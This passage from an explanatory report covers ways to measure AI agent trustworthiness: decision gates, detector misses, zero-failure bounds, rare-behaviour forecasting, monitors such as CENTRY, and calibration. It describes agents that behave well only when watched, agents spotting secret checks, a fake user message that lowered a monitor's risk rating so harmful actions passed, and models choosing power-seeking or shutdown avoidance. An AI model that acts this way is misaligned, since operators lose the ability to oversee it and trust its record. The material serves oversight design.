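| Signals that fire | Score | All conditions | τ = 0.60 | τ = 0.28 | τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | act | act | act | act |
| tests | 0.25 | refuse | act | act | refuse |
| secret | 0.30 | refuse | act | refuse | refuse |
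| boundary | 0.45 | refuse | act | refuse | refuse |
| secret, tests | 0.55 | refuse | act | refuse | refuse |
| boundary, tests | 0.70 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| boundary, secret | 0.75 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| all three | 1.00 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Zabolotnii proves that the two rules agree on every case exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25. The proof has three steps:

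1. If no signal fires, the score is 0. That is below any positive threshold, so both rules allow the action.
2. If the threshold is 0.25 or lower, any signal that fires adds at least 0.25 and brings the score up to the threshold. Both rules refuse, so they agree on all eight cases.
3. If the threshold is higher than 0.25, take the case in which only the test signal fires. It scores 0.25, so the score rule allows the action and the all-conditions rule refuses it.

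The same steps work for any number of signals, with the smallest weight in place of 0.25. They assume that the weights and the threshold are positive, that each signal is either 0 or 1, and that both rules use the same detectors. They also assume that each signal fires alone in at least one case in the set. Otherwise, step 3 can fail. For example, if the test signal fired only together with another one, the rules would still agree at a threshold of 0.30.

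At a threshold of 0.25 or lower, any single signal can veto an action and the weights no longer affect any decision, so the score rule is equivalent to the all-conditions rule. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a corresponding requirement for scores in which high values are good. With these three weights, an action that scores 0 on the condition with the lowest weight can still reach a total of 0.75, so every condition has a veto only if the threshold is above 0.75.

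Real detectors often return a probability, and then the two rules can't always agree. Suppose each of three signals has its own limit of 0.5, and the weights add up to 1. An action with 0.4 on all three signals should pass. Its combined score is 0.4 whatever the weights are, so the threshold must be above 0.4. An action with 0.6 on the signal with the smallest weight and 0 on the others should fail. That weight is at most one third, so the combined score is at most 0.2, and the threshold must be 0.2 or lower. No threshold meets both requirements. In the vendor's example, a message that is 85% likely to be asking for login details scores only 0.38 if nothing else is suspicious, so it isn't quarantined. Zabolotnii notes that the same vendor's guide to guardrails gives each hazard its own threshold.

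When signals are graded, separate limits can miss several moderate warnings that occur together. An action with three signals of 0.49 passes if each limit is 0.5, although the combination may well deserve attention. To catch both a single high signal and several moderate ones, an operator can let each limit block an action and use the weighted sum only to send further actions to review.

### Faults that no detector recognises

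Zabolotnii wrote the original cases and built the detectors. To get cases from another source, Zabolotnii had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write 124 new ones using GPT-5.5. Codex received the policy and a public description of the conditions, but not the detector code, the earlier cases or any results. It produced 79 faults and 45 controls.

The all-conditions rule let through 35 of the 79 faults (44%) and wrongly refused one control. The tuned score rule let through the same 35 faults. With the published settings, the score rule let through 78.

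Zabolotnii examined each of the 35 missed faults. Two were missed only because the test software hadn't created a link that the case depended on. Eleven were made-up passwords that the secret detector ignores by design, and six weakened a check inside a test, which the test detector wasn't meant to catch. The detectors should have caught the other 16 by their own specification, which is 26% of the 62 faults (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). These 16 included seven real-looking credentials, some split across several lines, and eight ways of disabling a whole group of tests.

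The 26% describes how well the detectors meet their specification, but an operator also needs to know whether the specification is good enough. Leaving out made-up passwords is reasonable because they harm nobody. But a weakened test can let a bug into the product even if no detector was assigned to catch weakened tests. If the six weakened tests stay in the count, 22 of 68 faults (32%) get through. Zabolotnii says that another check in the full system, which the experiment didn't include, would have to catch the weakened tests.

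Changing the decision rule can't catch a fault that no detector recognises. Such a fault produces the same signals as a clean change, so any rule that used only those signals and refused the fault would also refuse the clean change. Counting "unknown" as failure doesn't help either, because a detector that overlooks a password returns "pass". Catching these faults requires a better detector or another source of evidence.

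Attackers can also influence a detector that does recognise the danger. Zabolotnii cites an experiment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used a monitor that stopped any tool call it rated 3 out of 10 or higher for risk. When METR inserted a fake message from the user, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and the rating was below 3 in 12 of 30 runs. Making this rating a mandatory condition would have let the same 12 through.

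All of Zabolotnii's own cases are synthetic, written by hand or by a language model. The percentages apply to these test sets and don't estimate how often a deployed agent would cause harm or how much legitimate work strict conditions would delay.

### An index that stays positive after a limit breaks

A designer can also keep the separate measurements and calculate a summary beside them. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, do this with a viability index. They track drift in an agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups, and the stability of the system that monitors the agent. For each limit they calculate how much room is left:

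d = (limit − current value) / limit.

A d of 1 means that the agent is as far from the limit as possible, and at 0 or below the agent has reached or broken it. The index is a weighted average,

VI = 0.5 × d(drift) + 0.3 × d(fairness) + 0.2 × d(stability),

in which the software treats any d below −1 as −1.

Marín and Chaudhary work through a projected example of an agent that pre-screens loan applications. At first it blocks 12% of applications from every group. By the 500th application it blocks 38% from a minority group and still 12% from everyone else. The gap of 26 percentage points exceeds the limit of 25, so d(fairness) is −0.04. The other two values are still about 0.96 and 0.83. The index is therefore about 0.63, well within the range that Marín and Chaudhary call healthy, even though the agent has already broken the fairness limit.

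In this example, the index would have stayed positive however unfair the agent became. Drift and stability contribute about 0.65, and fairness can subtract at most 0.30, leaving at least about 0.35. That is also above 0.3, the threshold below which the software tightens its controls.

Besides calculating the index, the software classifies the agent by its worst single limit and would place it outside the safe region. Marín and Chaudhary state that a positive index doesn't prove that all limits hold. The averaging also distorts their forecast. At the 300th application, the trend in the index suggests that it will reach zero after another 1,219 applications, but the agent would break the fairness limit after only 181. They call such forecasts conservative, but predicting a breach too late is more dangerous than predicting it too early. As a remedy, they suggest forecasting each limit separately.

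In a second example, an attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to one destination, each below the bank's $5,000 threshold for a second approval. The index hardly moves from 0.91 because none of its three parts covers sequences of payments. A separate rule that looks at the whole sequence blocks the fifth transfer. Both examples are calculations from assumed numbers. Marín and Chaudhary haven't yet measured how often their software detects problems or raises false alarms.

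### Levels that people can read

A more readable summary sorts systems into a few levels according to written rules. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) designed such levels in *Update Opacity* for AI systems that change with each update, such as medical software. They begin with a trustworthiness profile, which lists what to measure and how. The measurements at time t form a vector m(t) = (m₁(t), …, mₙ(t)), and a function L maps it to one of K levels, T(t) = L(m(t)).

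In Ferrario and Hatherley's simplest example, the profile contains only accuracy, and cut-offs at 0.68 and 0.9 divide it into three levels. If accuracy falls below 0.9, the system drops a level and somebody has to decide what to do about it. A fall from 0.99 to 0.91 leaves the level unchanged, although the system now makes nine times as many errors. For such changes, they add separate thresholds at which users should hear about an update even though the level is the same.

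They prefer steps to a smooth curve because small fluctuations near a transition could otherwise keep changing the assessed level. That argument is doubtful, because a system whose accuracy alternates between 0.899 and 0.901 changes level each time under their scheme, while a smooth score would barely move. A rule that requires several readings in a row before changing the level, like TRAP's rule for promotions, would address the problem better.

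When a system has several measurements, someone has to decide which combinations belong to which level. *A Methodology for Auditable Trustworthiness Levels in AI Lifecycle Governance* (Ferrario, 2026) derives these rules from profiles that people have already labelled. The rules form a decision tree, a series of questions that lead to a level. For the loan agent, the first question in an invented tree might be whether the gap between groups exceeds 25 percentage points. If it does, the agent gets the lowest level whatever its accuracy. Another tree might start with accuracy and assign a level without checking the gap. Both trees produce a single level, but only the first prevents good accuracy from offsetting unfair treatment. An auditor can see this difference by reading the trees.

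The method also reports how close a profile is to a change of level and how far it has drifted, which gives an operator more information than the level does. Ferrario illustrates it only on synthetic histories, so it isn't known whether systems at higher levels behave better in use. A tree also reproduces the judgements of the people who labelled the examples. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) argues that weights and combination rules depend on the context and the designer, and that designers should therefore declare and justify them in a standard format.

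### Where one number is useful

A single combined score makes it easier to compare many systems and track them over time than a dozen separate measures do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and calculated twelve measures for each. They then averaged three dimensions: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes, and how well a model's confidence predicted its success. When they plotted this average against release date, they found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy had risen much faster.

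Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average and treat it as a hard constraint, because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time could otherwise score well. But their safety score is also an average, calculated as 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity, 1.0, in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor violation, of severity 0.25, in 4% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also report frequency and severity separately, and a hard constraint would need to use those two figures.

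An average can mislead even when it only ranks systems. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that for any set of positive weights, one system can have a higher average than another and still be worse on the dimension that matters most. With three equal weights, a system that scores 1, 1 and 0 averages 0.67 and ranks above one that scores 0.6 on all three dimensions, even if the 0 is for security. The paper concludes that a score may rank systems only after they have met the essential requirements. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) uses the same order for agents, allowing a weighted sum of failures only after the hard conditions have been checked.

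*AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten component scores into one from 0 to 100, because people find ten scores hard to compare across many agents. If security, the faithful use of tools or adherence to the expected steps scores 29.9 or less, the total can't exceed 30. This cap stops high scores elsewhere from making up for a very low score in one of those three, but it also means a small difference in one component can change the total sharply. If security had a tenth of the weight, an agent with 30 for security and 100 for everything else would score 93, while one with 29 for security would score 30.

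A single number is most useful for deciding what people should look at first. Suppose the invoice company's software has held 40 payments for review and its one reviewer can check ten before the deadline. A weighted sum of the amount, how new the payee is and how strong the warnings are can rank the payments. If the weights are poor, the reviewer may spend the afternoon on harmless bills and some suppliers will be paid late. Under the all-conditions rule, the 30 unchecked payments stay on hold, so a ranking mistake doesn't release a forged one.

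## What a record of good behaviour says about hidden risk

Suppose the invoice agent has now made 3,000 payments, and the company has found nothing wrong with any of them. The company wants to know how often the agent will fail in future. Statistics can put a precise limit on that rate if the 3,000 payments are a fair sample of later ones and the company would have noticed a bad one, but both conditions are hard to meet.

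### The limit after zero failures

Let p be the probability that the agent gets a payment wrong. If p stays constant and the payments are independent, so that one result doesn't affect another, the chance of n correct payments in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the failure rate at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
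3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean payments, the upper limit on the agent's failure rate is 3/3,000, or one bad payment in a thousand. An agent with a higher failure rate would produce this record less than 5% of the time.

Now suppose the company will accept only one bad payment in a million. The record hardly helps to decide whether the agent meets that target:

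| True failure rate | Chance of 3,000 clean payments |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% |

An agent that fails 100 times as often as the company allows still has a 74% chance of a clean record. The company would need about three million clean payments to support a claim that the agent meets the target. At 1,000 payments a day, that would take more than eight years, and the provider will probably replace the underlying model several times in that period. Each replacement restarts the count, unless someone can show that the new version fails no more often than the old one.

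Saying that the agent's failure rate is below one in a thousand with 95% probability requires a starting belief about p, which the limit doesn't use. Someone who starts by treating all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely gets almost the same limit. On that assumption, the chance that the next n payments will also be correct is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), so 3,000 clean payments give only about an even chance of another 3,000. A company with good reasons to expect a low failure rate would put the chance higher, but those reasons must come from outside the record.

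The calculation so far assumes that the company notices every bad payment. If its checks catch only a random half of them, visible failures occur at a rate of p/2. The limit of 3/n then applies to p/2, so the limit on p is 6/n. From the same 3,000 payments, the company can now conclude only that the failure rate is below one in 500, and meeting the one-in-a-million target takes six million payments. If the checks catch a share s of failures, the limit is 3/(sn).

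An average value of s can hide a kind of failure that the checks never catch, such as the weakened tests that Zabolotnii's detectors weren't designed to recognise. For that kind of failure s is 0, so no number of clean results can put an upper bound on how often it happens.

The payments may also be less independent than they look. If the agent paid 30 regular suppliers 100 times each and always handles a given supplier's bills the same way, the company has 30 independent trials rather than 3,000. The limit is then 3/30, or 10%.

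### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered programs that control aircraft or nuclear reactors. Such a program might be required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. At that rate, waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years when testing one copy of the program, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

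Testers repair the bugs they find, so the final program should be better than its record. Reliability growth models use the trend across repairs to predict the failure rate of the latest version. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last bug needed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

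Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argue that anyone who states a safety requirement as a number must also rigorously demonstrate that the system meets it. They observed that developers of the most critical software usually don't provide this demonstration, and that the requirements are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours or cycles had prompted the work. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims about reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for critical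 software but states that it is hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

The software may still be safe. A flight controller may fail only once in ten billion hours, but nobody can establish that rate by running it.

AI agents are in some ways easier to test than flight controllers. Butler and Finelli concede an exception for slow systems that testers can run very fast. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to 1.32 years. An invoice agent might handle only a few hundred bills a day, but its operator can run thousands of copies on simulated bills. One bad payment in a million is also a much weaker requirement than one failure in ten billion hours, so testing three million simulated payments may be feasible.

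The difficulty then becomes checking the results because, as Butler and Finelli point out, determining whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. An automated checker reduces this work, but if it misses half of the failures, the operator needs six million payments instead of three million. The calculation also assumes that the failure rate p is constant. If the rate changes over time, as it does for an agent whose memory grows with every job, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more tests.

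### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

A language model's output is usually partly random, so it might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply the next time. A test that samples one answer would probably record a pass, even though the request has a measurable chance of producing a harmful answer.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these chances to forecast failures that haven't yet occurred. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a randomly sampled output shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Their method has four steps:

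1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each test query, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words or by sampling many outputs.
2. Select the ten highest values.
3. Fit a straight line between −ln(−ln p) for these values and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of queries.

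On this line, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.03% and the worst of 1,000 has 0.25%, so −ln p falls from about 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase, the forecast probability for the worst query is 1.1% among 10,000 queries and 3.4% among 100,000. The developer can see the danger growing before any query has produced a harmful answer.

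To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the base models Anthropic trained them from. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates matter most because they give developers false confidence, and the forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

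The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer who makes a single forecast can't tell whether it falls in the 72% or the 28%.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that a deployment would produce at least one harmful answer. Using 1,000 queries, they predicted this chance for deployments of up to 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. They found it can be high even when no individual query is very dangerous. For instance, if each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 86%.

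Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. A model can word the same instructions in many other ways, so Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In that experiment, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about when the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

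Another experiment tested behaviour more relevant to an agent's trustworthiness. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job. Under these prompts, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two options, one of which was to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability that any prompt would lead the model to choose the bad option were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test sample had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The questions were synthetic, and a model may behave differently when it acts freely than when it chooses between two options.

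From 900 clean trials alone, the 3/n rule would support only an upper bound of one in 300 on the failure rate. The forecast can estimate rarer failures because it uses a graded measurement for each query and assumes a particular shape for the upper tail of those measurements. It also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may put it to new uses. Their largest deployment was at most 1,000 times the size of the test sample, whereas companies process billions of queries a day.

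They suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during live use as well. This probability could work as a state variable for one behaviour, since it can rise while the record of actual outputs is still clean. An operator would have to measure it separately for every behaviour of concern.

### Estimating several hidden risks at once

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that would estimate an AI system's risk from everything it does. They represent the risk as three hidden states, one each for the system's data, its hardware and its model. These states change slowly, and a separate fast-changing state describes the current interaction. At each step, CENTRY goes through a cycle:

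1. Predict: calculate how likely each possible next interaction is, meaning the input the system receives and the action it takes.
2. Surprise: observe the actual interaction and calculate −ln of the probability that the prediction gave it. The less likely the interaction was, the higher the surprise.
3. Explain: use the whole history of interactions to update the probability distribution of each hidden state, and convert the three risk states into ratings between 0 and 1.
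4. Regulate: compare each rating with its limit and, if necessary, restrict the system's data sources, computing resources or model.
5. Learn: adjust CENTRY's own parameters, then carry the estimates forward to the next prediction.

The design assumes that CENTRY can observe every input and action but nothing inside the system, that it has some way to intervene, and that the risks change more slowly than the interactions. The last assumption is plausible when a document collection gradually goes out of date, but it fits poorly with the agent whose safety held steady for 59 rounds and collapsed at the 60th.

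Banerjee and Raju illustrate the cycle with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. Asked about taking two medicines together, it answers confidently that no special review is needed, without citing a source. CENTRY had given such an answer a probability of 4%, so the surprise is −ln 0.04, or 3.22, above the alert threshold of 2.5. The ratings then point to the data:

| Component | Mean of hidden state | Risk rating | Limit |
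|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.50 | 0.977 | 0.3 |
| Hardware | −0.57 | 0.011 | 0.2 |
| Model | −0.45 | 0.036 | 0.2 |

Each state has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the rating is the probability that the state is above zero. CENTRY responds by switching off a poorly documented source and requiring two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer. It predicts that the data rating will then fall to 0.02.

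Banerjee and Raju chose all of these numbers themselves, including the estimate that attributes the incident to the data, so the example explains the arithmetic but can't show that CENTRY would find the right cause. The drop from 0.977 to 0.02 is calculated before the assistant has answered another question, using an assumed formula in which the intervention turns a state of z into 0.3z − 0.55 on average. When the same question comes up later, CENTRY puts the probability of another overconfident answer at 3.9%, almost the same as the 4% before the incident. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that they haven't yet validated CENTRY experimentally.

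Surprise also doesn't measure risk, since an assistant that has given the same dangerous advice since its first day is perfectly predictable. Banerjee and Raju make this point and base interventions on the ratings instead. But the ratings depend on what CENTRY has learned about which behaviour indicates which cause. They propose that it learn this from a database of past cases, supported by evidence such as controlled experiments and incident investigations. They would exclude CENTRY's own diagnoses from the database until independent evidence confirms them.

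The paper proves many guarantees, each under stated conditions. One is that all three risks will stay within their limits for a given period with a chosen probability. It requires CENTRY's estimates of the chance of a breach to be accurate to within a known margin. If the operator allows a 1% chance of any breach over 100 steps and divides it equally among the risks and steps, each risk may breach its limit at any one step with a probability of one in 30,000. By the 3/n rule, supporting a rate that low takes about 90,000 independent trials without a breach. The guarantee therefore depends on knowledge that takes many trials to obtain when breaches are rare.

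### When several causes fit the same behaviour

Banerjee and Raju also state that their division of risk among data, hardware and model is an accounting device. They don't claim that behaviour alone can uniquely identify each component's effect.

Suppose flaws in the data (D) and flaws in the model (M) affect the assistant's answers in exactly the same way, so a monitor observes only their sum. A total of 2 is consistent with D = 2 and M = 0, or with D = 0 and M = 2. A Bayesian monitor still estimates a split, but that split comes from its prior. If the prior for each is centred on zero with the same variance, the monitor estimates 1 and 1. If the prior variance for the data is four times as large, it estimates 1.6 and 0.4. More observations of the same sum would make the estimate of the total more precise but would not correct the split.

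According to Banerjee and Raju, a monitor can separate the components if each one affects the observations in its own way and there are at least as many observed quantities as hidden ones. To check this in practice, they propose changing one component at a time. A tester might give the assistant worse documents while keeping its model and hardware fixed, then see whether only the data rating rises.

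Two monitors can agree and both be wrong, so their agreement can't replace such a test. Banerjee and Raju prove that two copies of CENTRY with different starting beliefs will eventually agree if the assumed dynamics pull different estimates together. In the formula from the medicine example, any difference between two estimates shrinks by 70% at each step, even without new data.

### A clean record and two kinds of agent

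A more serious ambiguity concerns why an agent behaves well. Consider again an agent that would pay invoices correctly whether or not anyone checked, and another that does so only when a monitor is watching. Call them the reliable agent and the conditional agent. Bayes' rule says how evidence should change the odds between them:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | reliable) / P(evidence | conditional).

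If both agents always behave correctly when watched, either one is certain to produce a clean record on watched payments. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the record doesn't change the odds, whether it covers 3,000 payments or three million.

The record does rule out other explanations. Suppose the company starts with a 90% probability that its agent is reliable, 9% that it is careless and gets one payment in a hundred wrong, and 1% that it is conditional. A careless agent would have about an 8 in 100 trillion chance of making 3,000 payments without an error, so the company can dismiss that possibility. The probabilities are now 98.9% for reliable and 1.1% for conditional. The company is right to be more confident in its agent, but the agent is still 90 times as likely to be reliable as conditional, and the probability that it is conditional has risen slightly.

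The argument is weaker if the conditional agent makes mistakes. Suppose it sometimes fails to notice the monitor and makes a visibly bad payment in one of every thousand watched cases. It would then have only a 5% chance of making 3,000 clean payments, and the odds would rise from 90:1 to about 1,800:1. If the checks caught only half of its bad payments, the odds would rise to about 400:1.

A clean record can even lower the odds that an agent is reliable. If a reliable agent makes an honest mistake in one payment out of 3,000 on average, its chance of a perfect record is 37%. A conditional agent that takes extra care under observation might have a perfect record every time. In that case, a perfect record would lower the odds from 90 to 1 to about 33 to 1.

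CENTRY can't avoid this problem by observing more interactions, because an agent that behaves well whenever CENTRY observes it produces no surprising behaviour to explain. Measuring elicitation probabilities won't help either if the agent has zero chance of misbehaving on any query it recognises as a test.

### Evidence that could separate them

To change the odds, the company needs observations that the two agents would produce with different probabilities. It can get some by checking payments without the agent being able to tell. If a conditional agent misbehaves in 1% of the payments it believes are unwatched, 300 clean secret checks multiply the odds in favour of the reliable agent by about 20. If it misbehaves in one such payment in 10,000, the same checks multiply the odds by only 1.03.

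The checks also have to stay secret. An agent that recognised nine in ten of them would misbehave in only 0.1% of the checked payments, so 300 clean checks would multiply the odds by about 1.35 instead of 20. Models sometimes recognise tests, as the evidence from Anthropic's alignment audits will show, so an operator needs to measure how often this happens before relying on the result.

The company could also tell the agent that logging is off for a random half of its payments while an independent system records all of them. A higher rate of bad payments in that half would be strong evidence for the conditional agent. Finding no difference would mean less, because the agent may not have believed the message.

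People discover some consequences of an agent's actions whether or not a monitor is running. An unpaid supplier will complain, and the company's accountants will compare its books with the bank's statements. This evidence arrives late and covers only harms that somebody eventually notices. An agent that could predict which harms stay hidden might cause only those.

The two agents' activations may differ even when their outputs are identical. CENTRY assumes no access to the system's internals, which rules out this source of evidence. To use it, researchers need to show separately that a particular reading is more common in one kind of agent than in the other, because a reading equally common in both would again leave the odds unchanged. A later section examines attempts to read activations.

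The starting odds depend on what the company knows about how the developer trained the agent. If the company learns that the developer rewarded the agent for passing checks and never examined what it did between them, it might reasonably lower the odds from 90:1 to 9:1. Another 3,000 clean watched payments would not change the new odds if both agents behave perfectly when watched.

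## Calibrated confidence as a signal of when to rely on a system

Before each payment, the invoice company can also ask its agent how likely the payment is to be correct. A track record gives one failure rate for all payments, whereas a stated confidence could single out the doubtful ones. The agent might then pay on its own when it states 99% and ask a person to check when it states 60%. This works only if the agent's stated confidence matches how often its payments are correct.

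### Calibration and what it leaves out

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it states a probability of 80%. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave AI models 41 finance questions, three times each, with the relevant documents buried among irrelevant ones. The table below shows the results for Anthropic's Fable 5.

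| Stated confidence | Answers | Average stated | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 60% | 6 | 42.5% | 16.7% |
| 60–79% | 5 | 72.0% | 100% |
| 80–89% | 26 | 85.4% | 65.4% |
| 90–100% | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by the number of answers in each row. In this table it is (6 × 25.8 + 5 × 28.0 + 26 × 20.0 + 81 × 4.6) / 118, or about 10 percentage points, usually written as 0.10. The result depends on how the evaluator groups the answers, and a row with only five answers provides very little evidence about calibration.

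The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. If the true chance of success is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so a system gets its best expected score by stating what it believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

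Suppose the invoice agent gets 95% of payments right and states 95% confidence every time. Its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, which are both good scores, but its confidence doesn't help the company choose which payments to check. Discrimination, the ability to distinguish likely successes from likely failures, needs a separate measure, usually AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for an agent that always states 95%.

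*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports results for two confidence measures on a small coding model that succeeded in 22.5% of a set of command-line tasks. The first measure, based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words and then recalibrated, had an ECE of only 0.006 but an AUROC of 0.48. Its Brier score was 0.175, slightly worse than the 0.174 that would result from stating 22.5% for every task. The second measure, from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), uses the agent's whole sequence of steps. It had a worse ECE, at 0.075, but an AUROC of 0.70 and a Brier score of 0.165. Choosing by ECE would favor the first measure, which is useless for deciding when to rely on the model because it separates successes from failures no better than chance.

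### A threshold from costs

Let B be the gain from a success and C the loss from a failure, and count doing nothing as zero. A gate follows in three steps:

1. The expected value of acting is pB − (1 − p)C.
2. This is positive when p(B + C) > C.
3. The agent should therefore act when p > C/(B + C).

With B = 1 and C = 19, the threshold is 0.95, where acting breaks even on average. If the agent's stated confidence is 0.95 but it is right only 85% of the time, each action is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 19 = −2 on average.

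The threshold rises if a person could do the job instead. Suppose a reviewer always gets the payment right and costs r. Letting the system act alone is then better only when p > 1 − r/(B + C), a threshold of 0.99 for r = 0.2.

The confidence threshold also rises with the amount at stake. If paying without human review saves 2 euros of staff time and a wrong payment loses 50,000 euros, the threshold is 0.99996. An agent that states its confidence in whole percentages can't express that number. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 75,000 payments at that confidence level, with no errors, to verify it.

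Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how models make such decisions. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, chosen so that it could solve about half of them. Success paid $1 and failure cost $1, so the threshold for accepting was 0.5. The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, but those probabilities were too high. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures and made a profit of about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, although it barely improved at telling which ones it could solve. Both models are old, but the experiment shows that a sound decision rule loses money when the probabilities fed into it are wrong.

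When a gate accepts only answers above a confidence threshold, calibration matters most near that threshold, and an average over all confidence levels can hide poor calibration there. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found the same average calibration error, 0.12, for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 when they filled gaps in proofs. At the highest confidence level, the calibration error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.

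### TrustBench

*Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) presents TrustBench, software that combines calibrated confidence with other checks. TrustBench intercepts an action after the agent chooses it and before the agent executes it.

TrustBench first needs a calibration phase, in which the agent answers test questions from one domain and states its confidence in each answer. A second language model, Llama 3.2, scores the answers for correctness, informativeness and consistency. TrustBench then maps stated confidence to these scores using isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as confidence rises. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% earn an average score of 0.6, TrustBench will treat a later stated confidence of 90% as 0.6. It keeps a separate curve for each agent and domain.

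During live use, TrustBench also runs checks that don't require knowing the correct answer, such as whether cited sources exist, whether information is recent and whether the action breaks a safety rule. Plug-ins adapt these to a domain. The healthcare plug-in, for example, requires evidence from trusted medical sources. In the experiments, the combined score was

0.3 × calibrated confidence + 0.7 × runtime checks.

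The agent proceeds when the score is high, proceeds under logging and monitoring when the score is moderate, and must get a person's confirmation or stop when the score is low.

Sharma and colleagues tested several agents on medical exam questions (MedQA), financial calculations (FinQA) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Harmful actions included unsafe dosage advice, transactions that broke financial rules and false statements. The baseline was the harmful actions the agents took when nothing restricted them. Calibrated confidence alone reduced the harm only slightly. The full system cut it to between 10% and 13% of the baseline, which gives the headline figure of an 87% reduction. The median delay was below 200 milliseconds.

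Because the baseline contains only harmful actions, a gate that blocked everything would score 100%. The result means little unless we know what share of harmless actions TrustBench blocked. Sharma and colleagues describe task completion as high but give no figure for it or for the number of actions they tested. They also didn't test the runtime checks alone, so calibrated confidence may have added nothing to the full system.

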